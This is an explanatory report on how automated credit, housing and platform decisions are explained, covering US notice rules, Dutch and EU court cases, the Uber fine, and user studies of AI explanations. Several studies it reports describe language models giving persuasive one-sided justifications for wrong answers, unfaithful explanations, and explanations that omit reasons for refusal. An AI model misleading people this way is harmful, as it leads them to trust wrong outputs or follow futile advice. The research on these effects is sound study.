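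Some lenders combine a scoring program with a human review. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses her, the lender's reasons must come from what the employee considered. If her score is neither a clear pass nor a clear fail and an employee then refuses her, the reasons must come from both the scoring and the review. A lender that automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy on file must give the bankruptcy as a reason.

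### What the applicant reads

Lenders commonly store possible reasons as numbered standard phrases, called reason codes, and a program prints the phrases for the factors it selects. The phrases can be very short because the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The comments allow "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". The invented lender's whole explanation could be "Income. Missed payments. Length of residence."

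This applicant could probably guess that her income was too low. Other reasons are harder to interpret. The comments give "age of automobile" as an example of a factor that a lender must disclose even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. If she were given that reason, she might not know whether the lender thought her car was too old or too new.

The letter also need not include the figures. Without them, she would not learn that the lender had counted two missed payments, or that she could have got the loan with an income of €39,000. She could tell from the phrase "missed payments" that something was wrong if she had never missed one, but not if she had missed one and her file showed two.

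The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample forms for these letters. The best known is a checklist of 23 reasons, such as "Length of employment" and "Bankruptcy", followed by a space for anything else. A lender that uses the form properly meets its duty to state the reasons, so it has an incentive to stay close to the printed list. But it must give the actual reason rather than tick the closest one. For example, a lender that counts only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", even though the form's entries mention only "credit references".

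The invented lender would run into this problem with its applicant's income. The checklist includes "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", but the lender's formula ignores the amount. If the lender ticked that box, the applicant might apply for a smaller loan and get the same score. Another sample letter includes "Your income is below our minimum requirement". That would be false too, because she would have passed on the same income if she had missed no payments. The lender would have to write its own reason in the space at the end.

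She may also find two sets of reasons in one letter. If the lender used a credit score from an outside agency, a second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to disclose that score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about her credit. These factors explain the agency's score and don't replace the reasons for the lender's own decision. An applicant could easily confuse the two lists, particularly if "number of recent inquiries" appears in both.

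The sample forms include a statement that the agency "played no part in our decision" and cannot explain it. The Court of Justice of the European Union took nearly the opposite view in the SCHUFA case, where it treated the score as a decision in itself if a bank relies on it heavily. The US letter still gives the applicant a practical way to find errors, because it names the agency and tells her that she can get a free copy of her file within 60 days and dispute anything inaccurate. If somebody else's debt is on her record, she is more likely to discover it from that file than from the list of reasons.

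### Complex models

The sample checklist covers familiar facts such as income and employment, but newer models may use many others. According to DS News, the CFPB is concerned that lenders sometimes feed their algorithms data harvested from consumer surveillance. A lender could then refuse an applicant for reasons that seem to have little to do with her finances and that no box on the checklist describes.

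The CFPB responded with two circulars, which explain how it interprets the law. In the first, issued in May 2022, the CFPB said lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). It added that a lender can't excuse itself by arguing that its technology is too complicated, too opaque or too new. In the second, issued in September 2023, it said lenders could not rely on the checklist's sample reasons if these did not reflect the actual reason for the refusal, according to ICBA's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials by lenders using AI* (2023).

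CFPB examiners found that some car lenders had not validated that their processes for selecting reasons produced accurate results, according to JD Supra's *CFS Bites of the Month*, a review of legal developments in 2025. These lenders used scoring models with more than a thousand inputs. The finding doesn't show how many letters gave wrong reasons, and the lenders didn't know either.

Even a correct list of four reasons may explain little about a model with many inputs. Suppose an applicant scores 60 points below the comparison group because she loses 3 points on each of four inputs and a point or two on each of many others. A letter that named those four would account for only 12 of the 60 points. The lender could account for more of the gap by combining 30 inputs about her use of credit cards into one reason, but she would learn less about exactly what counted against her.

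### What is still in force in the United States

The CFPB withdrew 67 documents on 12 May 2025, including both circulars, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) says that lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in lawsuits, though these no longer state the regulator's official position.

The withdrawal of the circulars removed a clear warning about AI but left in place the rules on which it was based, including the duty to give reasons. In August 2026, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still required that reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", with no exception for complex models. A lender that can't identify the principal factors in its model's decision can't meet that requirement. The rule against ticking the closest box also remains, because it comes from the notes to the sample forms.

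Liput (2026) claims in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, a column in a mortgage trade magazine, that the CFPB issued a new "Circular 2026-03" on 5 May 2026 with much the same message about complex algorithms. The claim is unconfirmed, and Liput may have confused the circular with the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, whose number and contents are suspiciously similar.

The CFPB did change other parts of Regulation B, in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains that the rule removes all references to disparate impact, which means discrimination through a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than others. The letters must still give reasons, but some reasons may now be less useful for a challenge. For example, an applicant might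 learn that "length of residence" counted against her and suspect that the factor disadvantages recent immigrants. The new rule would make it harder for her to argue that this effect alone broke the law, although Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation.

### Uber, Ola and other Dutch cases

In the EU, people usually have to ask for an individual explanation, and some have had to sue. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued an important ruling on 4 April 2023 in cases about drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Metikoš (2025), in *Dun & Bradstreet en het recht op een uitleg*, reports that the court limited the GDPR's right to an explanation to the solely automated decisions that Article 22 covers, though he thinks a broader reading is also possible.

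This makes the right hard to use for a driver whose account has been blocked. The right depends on whether an employee properly assessed the case first, but the driver cannot tell this from the blocked account, and the company has the records that would show what happened.

Uber and Ola also objected that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or infringe other people's privacy. These objections failed, as they did for Twitter (now X) in a separate Amsterdam case in 2024. The court in that case held that a system could still count as fully automated even though people had helped design it. Metikoš writes that companies often raise these objections but courts rarely accept them as grounds for refusing an explanation.

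The bank Bunq had more success arguing that customers could misuse an explanation to avoid its fraud detection, which would undermine its duties under Dutch financial supervision law. A court in The Hague accepted this in September 2024. The danger is real, but a customer whom the system has wrongly flagged will find the argument hard to answer, because the bank wants to withhold the information that might show the mistake.

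Metikoš worries that the right to an explanation has become ineffective in practice. The regulators and courts that must weigh companies' objections are already overloaded, and he suspects that only the most determined and patient people will get their explanations. CK's dispute was still unresolved more than five years after the credit agency first lost in court. A court can act faster once the law is clear. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining automated decision-making* that an Austrian court applied the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the required information.

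### The €825 million fine

Regulators can also act without waiting for each person to sue, but this is not necessarily quicker. In 2020 the French human rights group La Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands. It fined Uber three times, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026):

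| Decision | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | €10 million | Failure to inform drivers |
| July 2024 | €290 million | Transfers of personal data outside the EU |
| August 2026 | €824,990,000 | Automated decisions about individual drivers |

The last fine, mentioned earlier, was for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. Uber deactivated accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. Drivers could not earn money through the platform while their accounts were blocked.

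Sterling, who reviewed the decision for Reuters, also reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber had not adequately informed the drivers. Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You* states more narrowly that Uber did not properly tell drivers when an automated system had made the decision. A driver needs to know that before asking for an explanation, but it does not explain the decision. None of these accounts mentions a finding that Uber gave individual drivers false reasons or refused their requests for reasons. The fine is therefore mainly evidence about decisions made without human involvement, and only indirect evidence about explanations.

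Uber called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews. An appeal may reduce or overturn the fine. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* notes that a Luxembourg court sent Amazon's €746 million fine back to the regulator. Even if Uber pays in full, a driver blocked in 2020 would still have to find out separately why it happened.

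### Why few people get as far as asking

Court cases can't show how often people receive a usable explanation, because someone who gets one has little reason to sue. The Dutch survey of 1,480 residents gives a better idea of how many people might ask. In April 2025, the research firm Invior invited 10,000 members of an online panel to take the survey for the Dutch data protection authority, and 15% completed it. Invior weighted the results by age and gender, but people who join online panels and answer questions about algorithms may still know more about the subject than most.

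Most respondents knew their basic data rights. According to PPC Land, 89% knew that they could ask an organisation what it does with their data, and 81% knew that they could have the data corrected or deleted. Fewer knew of the right to human intervention, and some of those who did may have been guessing, since 37% of respondents believed in a right that the researchers had invented, "not to be treated by a computer". Even among the most digitally skilled group, 40% thought they had no right to human oversight.

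To use a right, people must know about it and realise that it applies to them. The researchers described six situations and asked how likely it was that an algorithm using personal data had caused each one. When someone saw advertisements for party supplies after shopping for them online, 87% thought an algorithm was probably responsible. Only 39% thought so when large companies repeatedly rejected a job applicant, and 36% when a housing applicant was never invited to view a property. People were least likely to suspect an algorithm in these two situations, which are among those where an explanation would matter most.

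The housing example came from the real case of a man named Jason, who had waited a long time for social housing but never got invited to viewings. He asked for his data and discovered that software had put him in the wrong category because his income had been miscalculated. A copy of his data was enough to reveal the problem, but he had to suspect something was wrong before he could ask for it.

In the same survey, 19% of respondents (roughly 280 people) said that an organisation had made a decision against them without being able to explain why. Their examples included job rejections, blocked accounts, fines and refused loans. PPC Land treats all of these as automated decisions, but according to its description, the question covered any unexplained decision, so humans may have made some of them. The 19% figure also doesn't show how many other respondents had asked for an explanation and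 received a good one.

Of those 19%, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% contacted the data protection authority, and 39% did not complain at all. Among those who did not complain, 31% had not known that they could, 27% had not known where or how, and 18% saw no point. Participants in later focus groups said that they would not know where to start and doubted that anyone would believe them.

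## Do explanations help non-experts judge a system?

Suppose a case worker at the invented lender has to decide whether to follow the program's recommendation to refuse an applicant. An explanation might please him, teach him how the program works, make him trust it more or help him notice that the recommendation is wrong. It can have any of these effects without the others, but researchers often measure one and draw conclusions about another.

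### Satisfaction, comprehension, trust and reliance

| Outcome | What it means | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | People like the explanation and feel they understand it | Ratings of the explanation, for example as useful or complete |
| Comprehension | People can show that they understand it | Questions with right answers, such as what the system would do with different data |
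| Trust | People believe they can depend on the system | Ratings of the system, or of their willingness to use it |
| Appropriate reliance | People accept the system's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong | A comparison of their decisions with the correct answers |

Researchers can easily mistake satisfaction with an explanation for understanding. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists a question about whether an AI system was "confusing or not confusing" among the measures of understanding. But someone who has misunderstood an explanation may not find it confusing.

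Feeling that they understand a system can also make people trust it more. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants rated their understanding and trust higher when a language model explained charts about an AI's decisions. The analysis suggests that they trusted the AI more partly because they felt they understood it. A mistaken feeling of understanding would presumably have the same effect.

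*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 18 people understood reasoning traces, the text that some language models generate before they answer. The participants understood the traces more accurately from interactive diagrams than from the raw text.

People can understand a system and still be unable to tell when it is wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) distinguishes between predicting what a model will do and judging whether a particular answer is correct. A case worker who knows a lender's formula can predict any applicant's score, but knowing the formula doesn't help him spot a score based on a false record.

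To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need to know how often people accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose the program is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, the case worker accepts 60 of the 80 right recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so he judges 70 cases correctly. With explanations, he accepts 72 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones, so he judges 78 correctly. His accuracy improves only because he agrees more often with a program that is usually right, and he now catches 6 of its 20 mistakes instead of 10.

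Accepting incorrect output is called overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two main ways to reduce it: encouraging people to consider the evidence themselves, and explaining the system so that they know how reliable it is.

### Do explanations make people too agreeable?

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendations, whether or not they were correct. *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites two 2025 studies that support the same conclusion, one by Kim and colleagues and one by Steyvers and colleagues.

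People don't accept every explanation, however. In a 2019 experiment by Nourani and colleagues, 60 participants underestimated the accuracy of an image-recognition system when its explanations made no sense to them (cited in Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*). False explanations that do make sense are harder to spot. Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that people who saw only unfaithful explanations trusted a language model's responses as much as people who saw only genuine ones (cited in Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*).

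People also overrate their own understanding. In 2021, Chromik and colleagues showed SHAP explanations to people without technical training. The participants became less confident in their understanding after the researchers examined it.

Some researchers use "cognitive forcing" to make people think harder, for example by asking for their own answer before showing them the AI's. *Justified or Just Convincing?* reports that such methods reduce overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. People may become more sceptical and reject more wrong answers, but also reject more right ones because they are no better at telling them apart.

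### Arguments for and against an answer

In May 2026, Palod and colleagues published an experiment on whether different kinds of explanation help people judge a language model's answers. They recruited 125 high-school graduates online and gave each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most could not easily solve the problems themselves. They saw answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. They earned a fixed $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgment.

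The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw either R1's reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, a justification of the answer, or arguments for and against it. A second model wrote the justifications and the two-sided arguments. The researchers told it to explain why the answer was correct even when the answer was wrong, so the one-sided justifications were sometimes confident arguments for wrong answers.

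| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | n/a |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 64.0% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

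In the paper's results, people who saw the reasoning trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones. They also judged as many answers correctly as people who saw arguments for both sides. According to the abstract, reasoning traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative", and only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

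The paper also reports "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It says reasoning traces and justifications significantly increased false trust, but in its results false trust was highest for people who saw only the answer, at 47.3%. It was 43.9% with the one-sided justification, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with both sides. The paper attributes the high figure for the answer-only group to participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups had the same limitation.

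The abstract's claim about one-sided justifications is better supported. People who saw one had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer compared with people who saw both sides, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). The researchers compared the other groups only with the two-sided group, and found no significant difference in how often they accepted wrong answers. They did not test whether a one-sided justification was worse than no explanation.

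Two-sided arguments are less clearly better than no explanation. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between problems, the two-sided group judged more answers correctly than the answer-only group (p = 0.032). But the simple difference was 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0, so the true difference could be zero.

The two-sided arguments may have worked partly by making people more doubtful of right answers as well as wrong ones. People who saw both sides accepted wrong answers less often than people who saw only the case for an answer, by 11 percentage points, but they also accepted right answers less often, by 6 points. When R1's answer was right, the second model still had to argue against it. In the paper's example, a correctly solved integral, the arguments against mostly list mistakes that someone could have made,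 such as getting a sign wrong, which is no evidence that R1 made any of them.

People's own knowledge seems to matter too. On problems that participants thought they could solve with more time, those who saw both sides judged 64.0% of the answers correctly, compared with 47.4% for those who saw only the answer. On problems participants said they couldn't solve, they judged 56.7% correctly with both sides and 58.9% with the reasoning trace. Opposing arguments may be most useful to people who know enough to weigh them. These subgroups are small, though, and the difference between 56.7% and 58.9% could easily be due to chance.

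The participants' ratings would have been a poor guide to which explanation to use. They most often rated the one-sided justification as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, although the model that wrote it had seen only the problem and the answer. The group that saw this justification also accepted the most wrong answers. When participants called a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. They gave these ratings after judging the answers, so some may have found a trace helpful because the answer had already convinced them.

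### Which errors do readers notice?

A reader who can't check an answer might still notice something wrong with the explanation. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text. A language model explained step by step whether the behaviour in each scenario was acceptable. The researchers left some explanations sound and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

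Each of 800 participants saw one explanation. They said whether it contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the model's judgment and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Explanation | Participants who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
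| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People often noticed contradictions and invented details and trusted the system less because of them, so the abstract's statement that users often base trust on agreement "regardless of flaws" is too broad. Missing steps were much harder to spot. Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but they can only notice a missing step if they know what should have been there. For example, if a lender's letter mentioned low income but left out two missed payments, nothing in the letter would look wrong.

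When participants missed an error in an explanation, they trusted the system almost as much as when the explanation was sound (3.12 compared with 3.23). When they reported an error, their average trust was 1.99. This does not prove that noticing the error lowered their trust, because people who already distrusted the system may have read more critically.

Missing steps are also common in practice. They were the most frequent error when Park and colleagues examined unaltered explanations from six models. The participants may have done better than ordinary readers would, since the researchers asked them directly whether there was an error. On the other hand, some may have thought a missing step was too obvious to state.

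The researchers also varied how confident the explanations sounded. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with words such as "might" and "perhaps", 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of those with words such as "definitely" and "obviously". Agreement and trust hardly changed. The percentages appear to include explanations without errors, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms.

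This result can be reconciled with the Dutch regulator's draft guidance, which warns against words such as "may" and "could" in explanations. If a lender's program counted two missed payments, the lender should say so plainly. But it should be tentative about whether the applicant would have repaid the loan, because it doesn't know, and confident wording could discourage her or a case worker from questioning the decision.

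### Novices' trust

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) found signs that people with less technical knowledge find explanations convincing, even though they might be expected to have trouble following them. Ten novices and ten machine-learning experts used DashAI, a program for building models without writing code. They produced three kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, then filled in questionnaires about their satisfaction and trust.

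The novices rated the explanations more positively than the experts did and tended to trust the system more readily. The experts more often complained that the explanations lacked detail or were incomplete, possibly because experts know what an explanation could have included.

The evidence for this difference is weak. With only 20 participants, the difference in satisfaction was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). The trust questionnaire's internal consistency was 0.60, below the 0.70 that researchers usually want, so its questions may not all have measured the same thing.

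Even a clear difference between novices and experts would not show which group was right. If the models were accurate, the novices' trust may have been justified and the experts too critical. The researchers didn't test whether novices trusted the system when it was wrong. The paper also concludes that the explanations improved participants' confidence and their sense that they could predict the system, but every participant saw explanations, so there was no comparison group.

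### Giving readers something to check

An explanation can improve people's judgment without making them more trusting. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, showed 98 English speakers handwritten digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. With each digit, participants saw a program's classification and three examples of the predicted digit. They judged whether the program was right about each of 36 digits, half of which it had misclassified.

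The usual way to choose examples is to find those most similar to the new image. This can hide an error. If the program mistakes a 6 for a 7, it will search its examples of 7 for the ones that look most like this 6, and the reader will see three odd-looking 7s that seem to confirm the mistake. Ford and Keane chose typical examples instead:

1. They used LIME and a related method to find the parts of the image that mattered most for recognising each digit.
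2. They made an average version of each digit from the training images, using the median value of each pixel.
3. They selected the three training images that differed least from that average in the important parts.

With typical examples, a 6 misread as a 7 appears beside three ordinary 7s, and someone who has never seen Kannada can notice that it doesn't match. Participants who saw these examples judged 70% of the readings correctly, compared with 65% for those who saw the most similar examples. They rated the program's mistakes as less likely to be correct (2.49 out of 5, compared with 2.83) but were just as confident in its correct readings. They also took less time, about 13 seconds per digit instead of 16.

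The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the system, how satisfied they were, or how helpful they found the examples. Questionnaires alone would not have detected the improvement. Because everyone saw examples of some kind, the experiment can't show whether typical examples are better than none.

Explanations from a language model can also help when readers have enough information to check them. *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites a 2024 argument by Fok and Weld that explanations rarely help people and AI perform better together because they don't help people verify the answer. Questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, are an exception because they test reasoning about short texts, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text.

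*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports results for four groups who answered such questions with an AI's help:

| Help given with the AI's prediction | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's estimated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
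| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its predictions would have done better by always accepting them. Those who also saw a language model's explanations did better than the AI alone, and the explanations helped both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. This differs from the earlier finding that explanations simply increase agreement. The result may not apply to tasks where readers can't check the reasoning, and the paper recommends different kinds of support for different tasks.

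Sources can also give readers something to check. Palod and colleagues report that in a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* similarly concludes that people need relevant information from outside the model to verify its answers.

These designs all let people compare the system's output with something else, such as a typical digit, a passage of text or an independent source. The invented lender could do this by showing a case worker the payslip beside the income that the program used. Another paragraph on why income matters would give him nothing to compare. If the lender wanted to show him arguments on both sides, the opposing argument should name something specific to the applicant, such as savings that the program had ignored,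 because a general warning that the score could be wrong would apply equally to every applicant.

It is hard to say how much any of these designs would help, partly because the samples are small. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 800 per group, or about 200 people instead of 25, to have a good chance of detecting the seven-point difference between seeing only the answer and seeing both sides. They might need even more people because one person's judgments tend to be similar.

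The best design also depends on how often the system is wrong. Palod and colleagues made half of the answers wrong so that accepting everything would not be a good strategy. If 90% of the answers were right and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, those who saw reasoning traces would judge about 72% correctly. Those who saw both sides would judge about 66% correctly, because most of the extra answers they doubted would be right. People might accept more answers from a system they found reliable, so an operator would have to test explanations at its own system's error rate.

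The participants in all of these experiments also had little personal stake in the result. They judged exam answers, digits or other people's behaviour, usually for a small payment. A rejected applicant has much more reason to read an explanation carefully, but also a reason to doubt it.

The refused loan applicant's case is also harder to study. Researchers know which exam answers are right and which digits the program has misread, so they can count how often people notice the errors. A lender usually can't check its prediction about someone it refused, so nobody can tell whether she was right to accept the prediction.

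## Can people act on an explanation or challenge a decision with it?

Someone refused a loan can use an explanation for recourse, by changing something and applying again, or for contestation, by arguing that the lender should not have refused her. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) give the example of a job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got him an interview. He can now look for an internship, but he has no new reason to think that the employer was wrong.

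Recourse and contestation start from opposite assumptions about whether a decision was correct. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026), a borrower who seeks recourse accepts the lender's view that she would not have repaid the loan and wants to become someone who would, while a borrower who contests the refusal believes she would have repaid it. Advice to earn more could therefore help a borrower whose file is correct, but it could lead one whose file is wrong to look for a better-paid job when she only needed to correct the record.

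### Planning and accountability

Vredenburgh's influential 2022 defence of a right to explanation rests on what she calls informed self-advocacy, roughly the ability to look after one's own interests when dealing with an institution. People need this ability before a decision, to learn the rules and plan around them, and afterwards, to hold the institution to account if it treated them wrongly. An opaque model interferes with both. A borrower can't prepare if she doesn't know what the lender looks for, and she can't object to anything specific if she doesn't know what it did with her data.

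Huang and Grote describe two criticisms of a right to explanation. Some critics say it demands far more of algorithms than people demand of service industries, public policy or even science. Others doubt that laypeople can use the explanations, because interpreting them correctly takes statistical and specialist knowledge. The double standard seems defensible, since a letting agent with poor judgment affects only the people he deals with, while a faulty scoring model can affect applicants across a country. The second criticism is harder to answer in general, because whether laypeople can use an explanation depends on the explanation and on what they want to do with it.

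Philosophers also disagree about how valuable recourse is. Huang and Grote report that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano see it as a basic good, because people can plan their lives only if they can rely on having a way to avoid a bad outcome. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that research on recourse usually begins after a goal, such as getting credit or a university place, has been fixed. This objection matters more for a system that steers students towards a career than for one that decides on a loan the person applied for.

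### Advice that leads to a second refusal

Recourse is useful only if following the advice changes the decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tests whether explanations written by language models meet this standard. In one constructed case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has net assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home suitable to live in. Under the federal rules, either fact alone bars the family.

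Gemma-4-12B, a small language model, received the rules and the application and wrote in its explanation that the family's assets exceeded $100,000. This is true, and the model cited the right regulation. But if the family brought their assets below the limit and applied again, the housing agency would still refuse them because they own a home. The model also wrote that the assets ruled out admission "regardless of other qualifying factors", which is true but could easily suggest that the assets were the only problem.

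Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites could reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. A student who wants one kind of federal aid doesn't get recourse from advice to apply for another. In symbols, let *x* be the person's details, *D* the decision rule, and Δ the facts that the explanation cites, leaving out any that define the request. Then:

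the explanation is recourse-valid ⇔ D(y) = "allow" for some y that differs from x only in Δ

In the housing case, Δ contains only the family's assets. The family still owns a home whatever value those assets take, so every possible *y* leads to a refusal.

A "reason", in the strict sense used here, is a set of facts that guarantees a refusal whatever the other facts are, and that would no longer guarantee it if any fact were removed from the set. The family has two such reasons, its assets and its home. In general, to get a different decision, a person has to change at least one fact in every reason. An explanation that names only one reason can therefore show a person how to get a different decision only if that reason shares a fact with each of the others.

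A points system can work differently from most eligibility rules, which don't let people make up for a problem in one area with a strength in another. The invented lender's applicant has only one reason in this sense, which combines her income, missed payments and years at her address. She could reach 400 points by changing any one of them enough, so an explanation that named just one would be recourse-valid.

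Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into small programs. Three cover US benefits (food assistance, public housing and federal student aid), and four control what computer users or software may do. Each program uses between 5 and 10 facts, few enough to check every combination. In public housing, 2,204 of the 2,292 combinations that lead to refusal involve at least two reasons, and naming only one of them is never enough. In six of the seven systems, no single reason is enough in at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons. In the seventh, which controls access to software code, the reasons share a fact about the user's role, so any one of them is enough. These figures count possible combinations, so they don't show how many real families have two reasons for refusal at once.

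### What 20 language models told people

Arunkumar's main experiment used 420 cases, half with several reasons for refusal and half with one. Twenty language models produced 141,750 explanations in response to various prompts. The larger models explained only the cases with several reasons. In the standard version, a model received the request, the decision and the rules, and wrote two to four sentences for an audit log. Another language model then listed the facts each explanation cited, and a program worked out whether changing those facts could reverse the decision.

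The experiment also tested whether common ways of checking explanations would catch the failures. The table shows how likely each check was to score a working explanation above a failing one when there were several reasons for refusal. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Check | Score |
|---|---|
| Does the explanation name a reason that really applied? | 0.49 |
| How completely does it cover any one reason? | 0.48 |
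| A language model judges whether the reasons are correct | 0.56 to 0.62 |
| A language model judges whether acting on the explanation would work | 0.67 to 0.97 |

When there was only one reason for refusal, checking whether the explanation named a real reason worked well, scoring 0.93 for the small models. This fits the argument that people need to hear every independent reason for a refusal, since naming one real reason is enough only when there are no others. The housing explanation would therefore pass the usual tests of faithfulness. The range in the last row comes from three different judges, so an operator would have to test its chosen judge before relying on it.

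When a refusal had several reasons, the five frontier models gave recourse-valid explanations 92–99% of the time, compared with 23–70% for the 11 smallest models. Four open models improved from 40–77% to 89–99% when they could reason longer before answering. Even the frontier models averaged only 84% when a refusal had four or more independent reasons, and people refused for that many reasons probably need help most.

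Asking three small models to tell the person exactly what to change made almost no difference to the share of explanations that were recourse-valid. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised that share by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had scored below 90%. Three small models averaged 95% when the prompt included all the reasons, which a program had already worked out.

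The best open model also did much worse without access to the rules, falling from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on public housing. A case worker who asked a chatbot for a letter and pasted in only the application and the refusal would be giving it just as little information.

Complete explanations are longer. When asked for every rule, the small models cited an average of 4.6 facts instead of 3.3, and nearly all of them cited a larger share of irrelevant facts. The official comments on US credit letters say that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, but someone disqualified for five independent reasons would need to know all five. Arunkumar recommends that explanations of eligibility decisions either name every reason or tell the person that more than one applies.

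Recourse validity is a generous measure because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would reverse the decision, even if the explanation suggests a different change. "You need fewer missed payments" would pass for the invented lender's applicant, although one fewer missed payment would not get her the loan. When 13 models wrote directly to the person, 37% to 95% of their explanations were recourse-valid, but following the advice as written worked only 8% to 56% of the time.

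Sometimes no advice can help an applicant get approved. In 86% of the possible public housing refusals with several reasons, facts the applicant could not change were enough on their own for a refusal. A useful explanation would include this, but Arunkumar did not measure whether the models' explanations did.

The study is a preprint by a single author, who also did the only human check of the extracted facts, on 200 explanations. The cases are invented and the rules are simplified. For example, the food assistance rules cover only people who live alone. No real applicants took part, so the study can't measure how often people follow bad advice or how it affects them. These limits affect the percentages, but not the logical point that a family disqualified for two independent reasons has to resolve both.

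### What would show that a decision was wrong?

Someone who wants to contest a decision needs different information. Huang and Grote define contestability as giving people enough information to have a basis for demanding that the decision be revoked. They see clear advantages in counterfactuals, which are easy to produce, work with any model, and use a kind of reasoning that people learn as children. But they doubt that counterfactuals often provide grounds for revoking a decision.

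A counterfactual explanation may not help people find errors in their data, because the nearest counterfactual may not involve the wrong entry. Suppose the invented lender sent the applicant a letter stating that she needed an income of €39,000. If it had recorded her €39,000 income as €30,000, she would see the mistake at once, but she could not use the same letter to find an error in her record of missed payments.

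Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. The applicant could enter zero missed payments, see a score of 424, and demand a review with her bank statements as proof. She would still have to work out which entry to test, so she would also need to see the data on her file. Huang and Grote note that when people contest a decision, they have to find the error themselves, whereas developers and operators have to show that a model is reliable overall.

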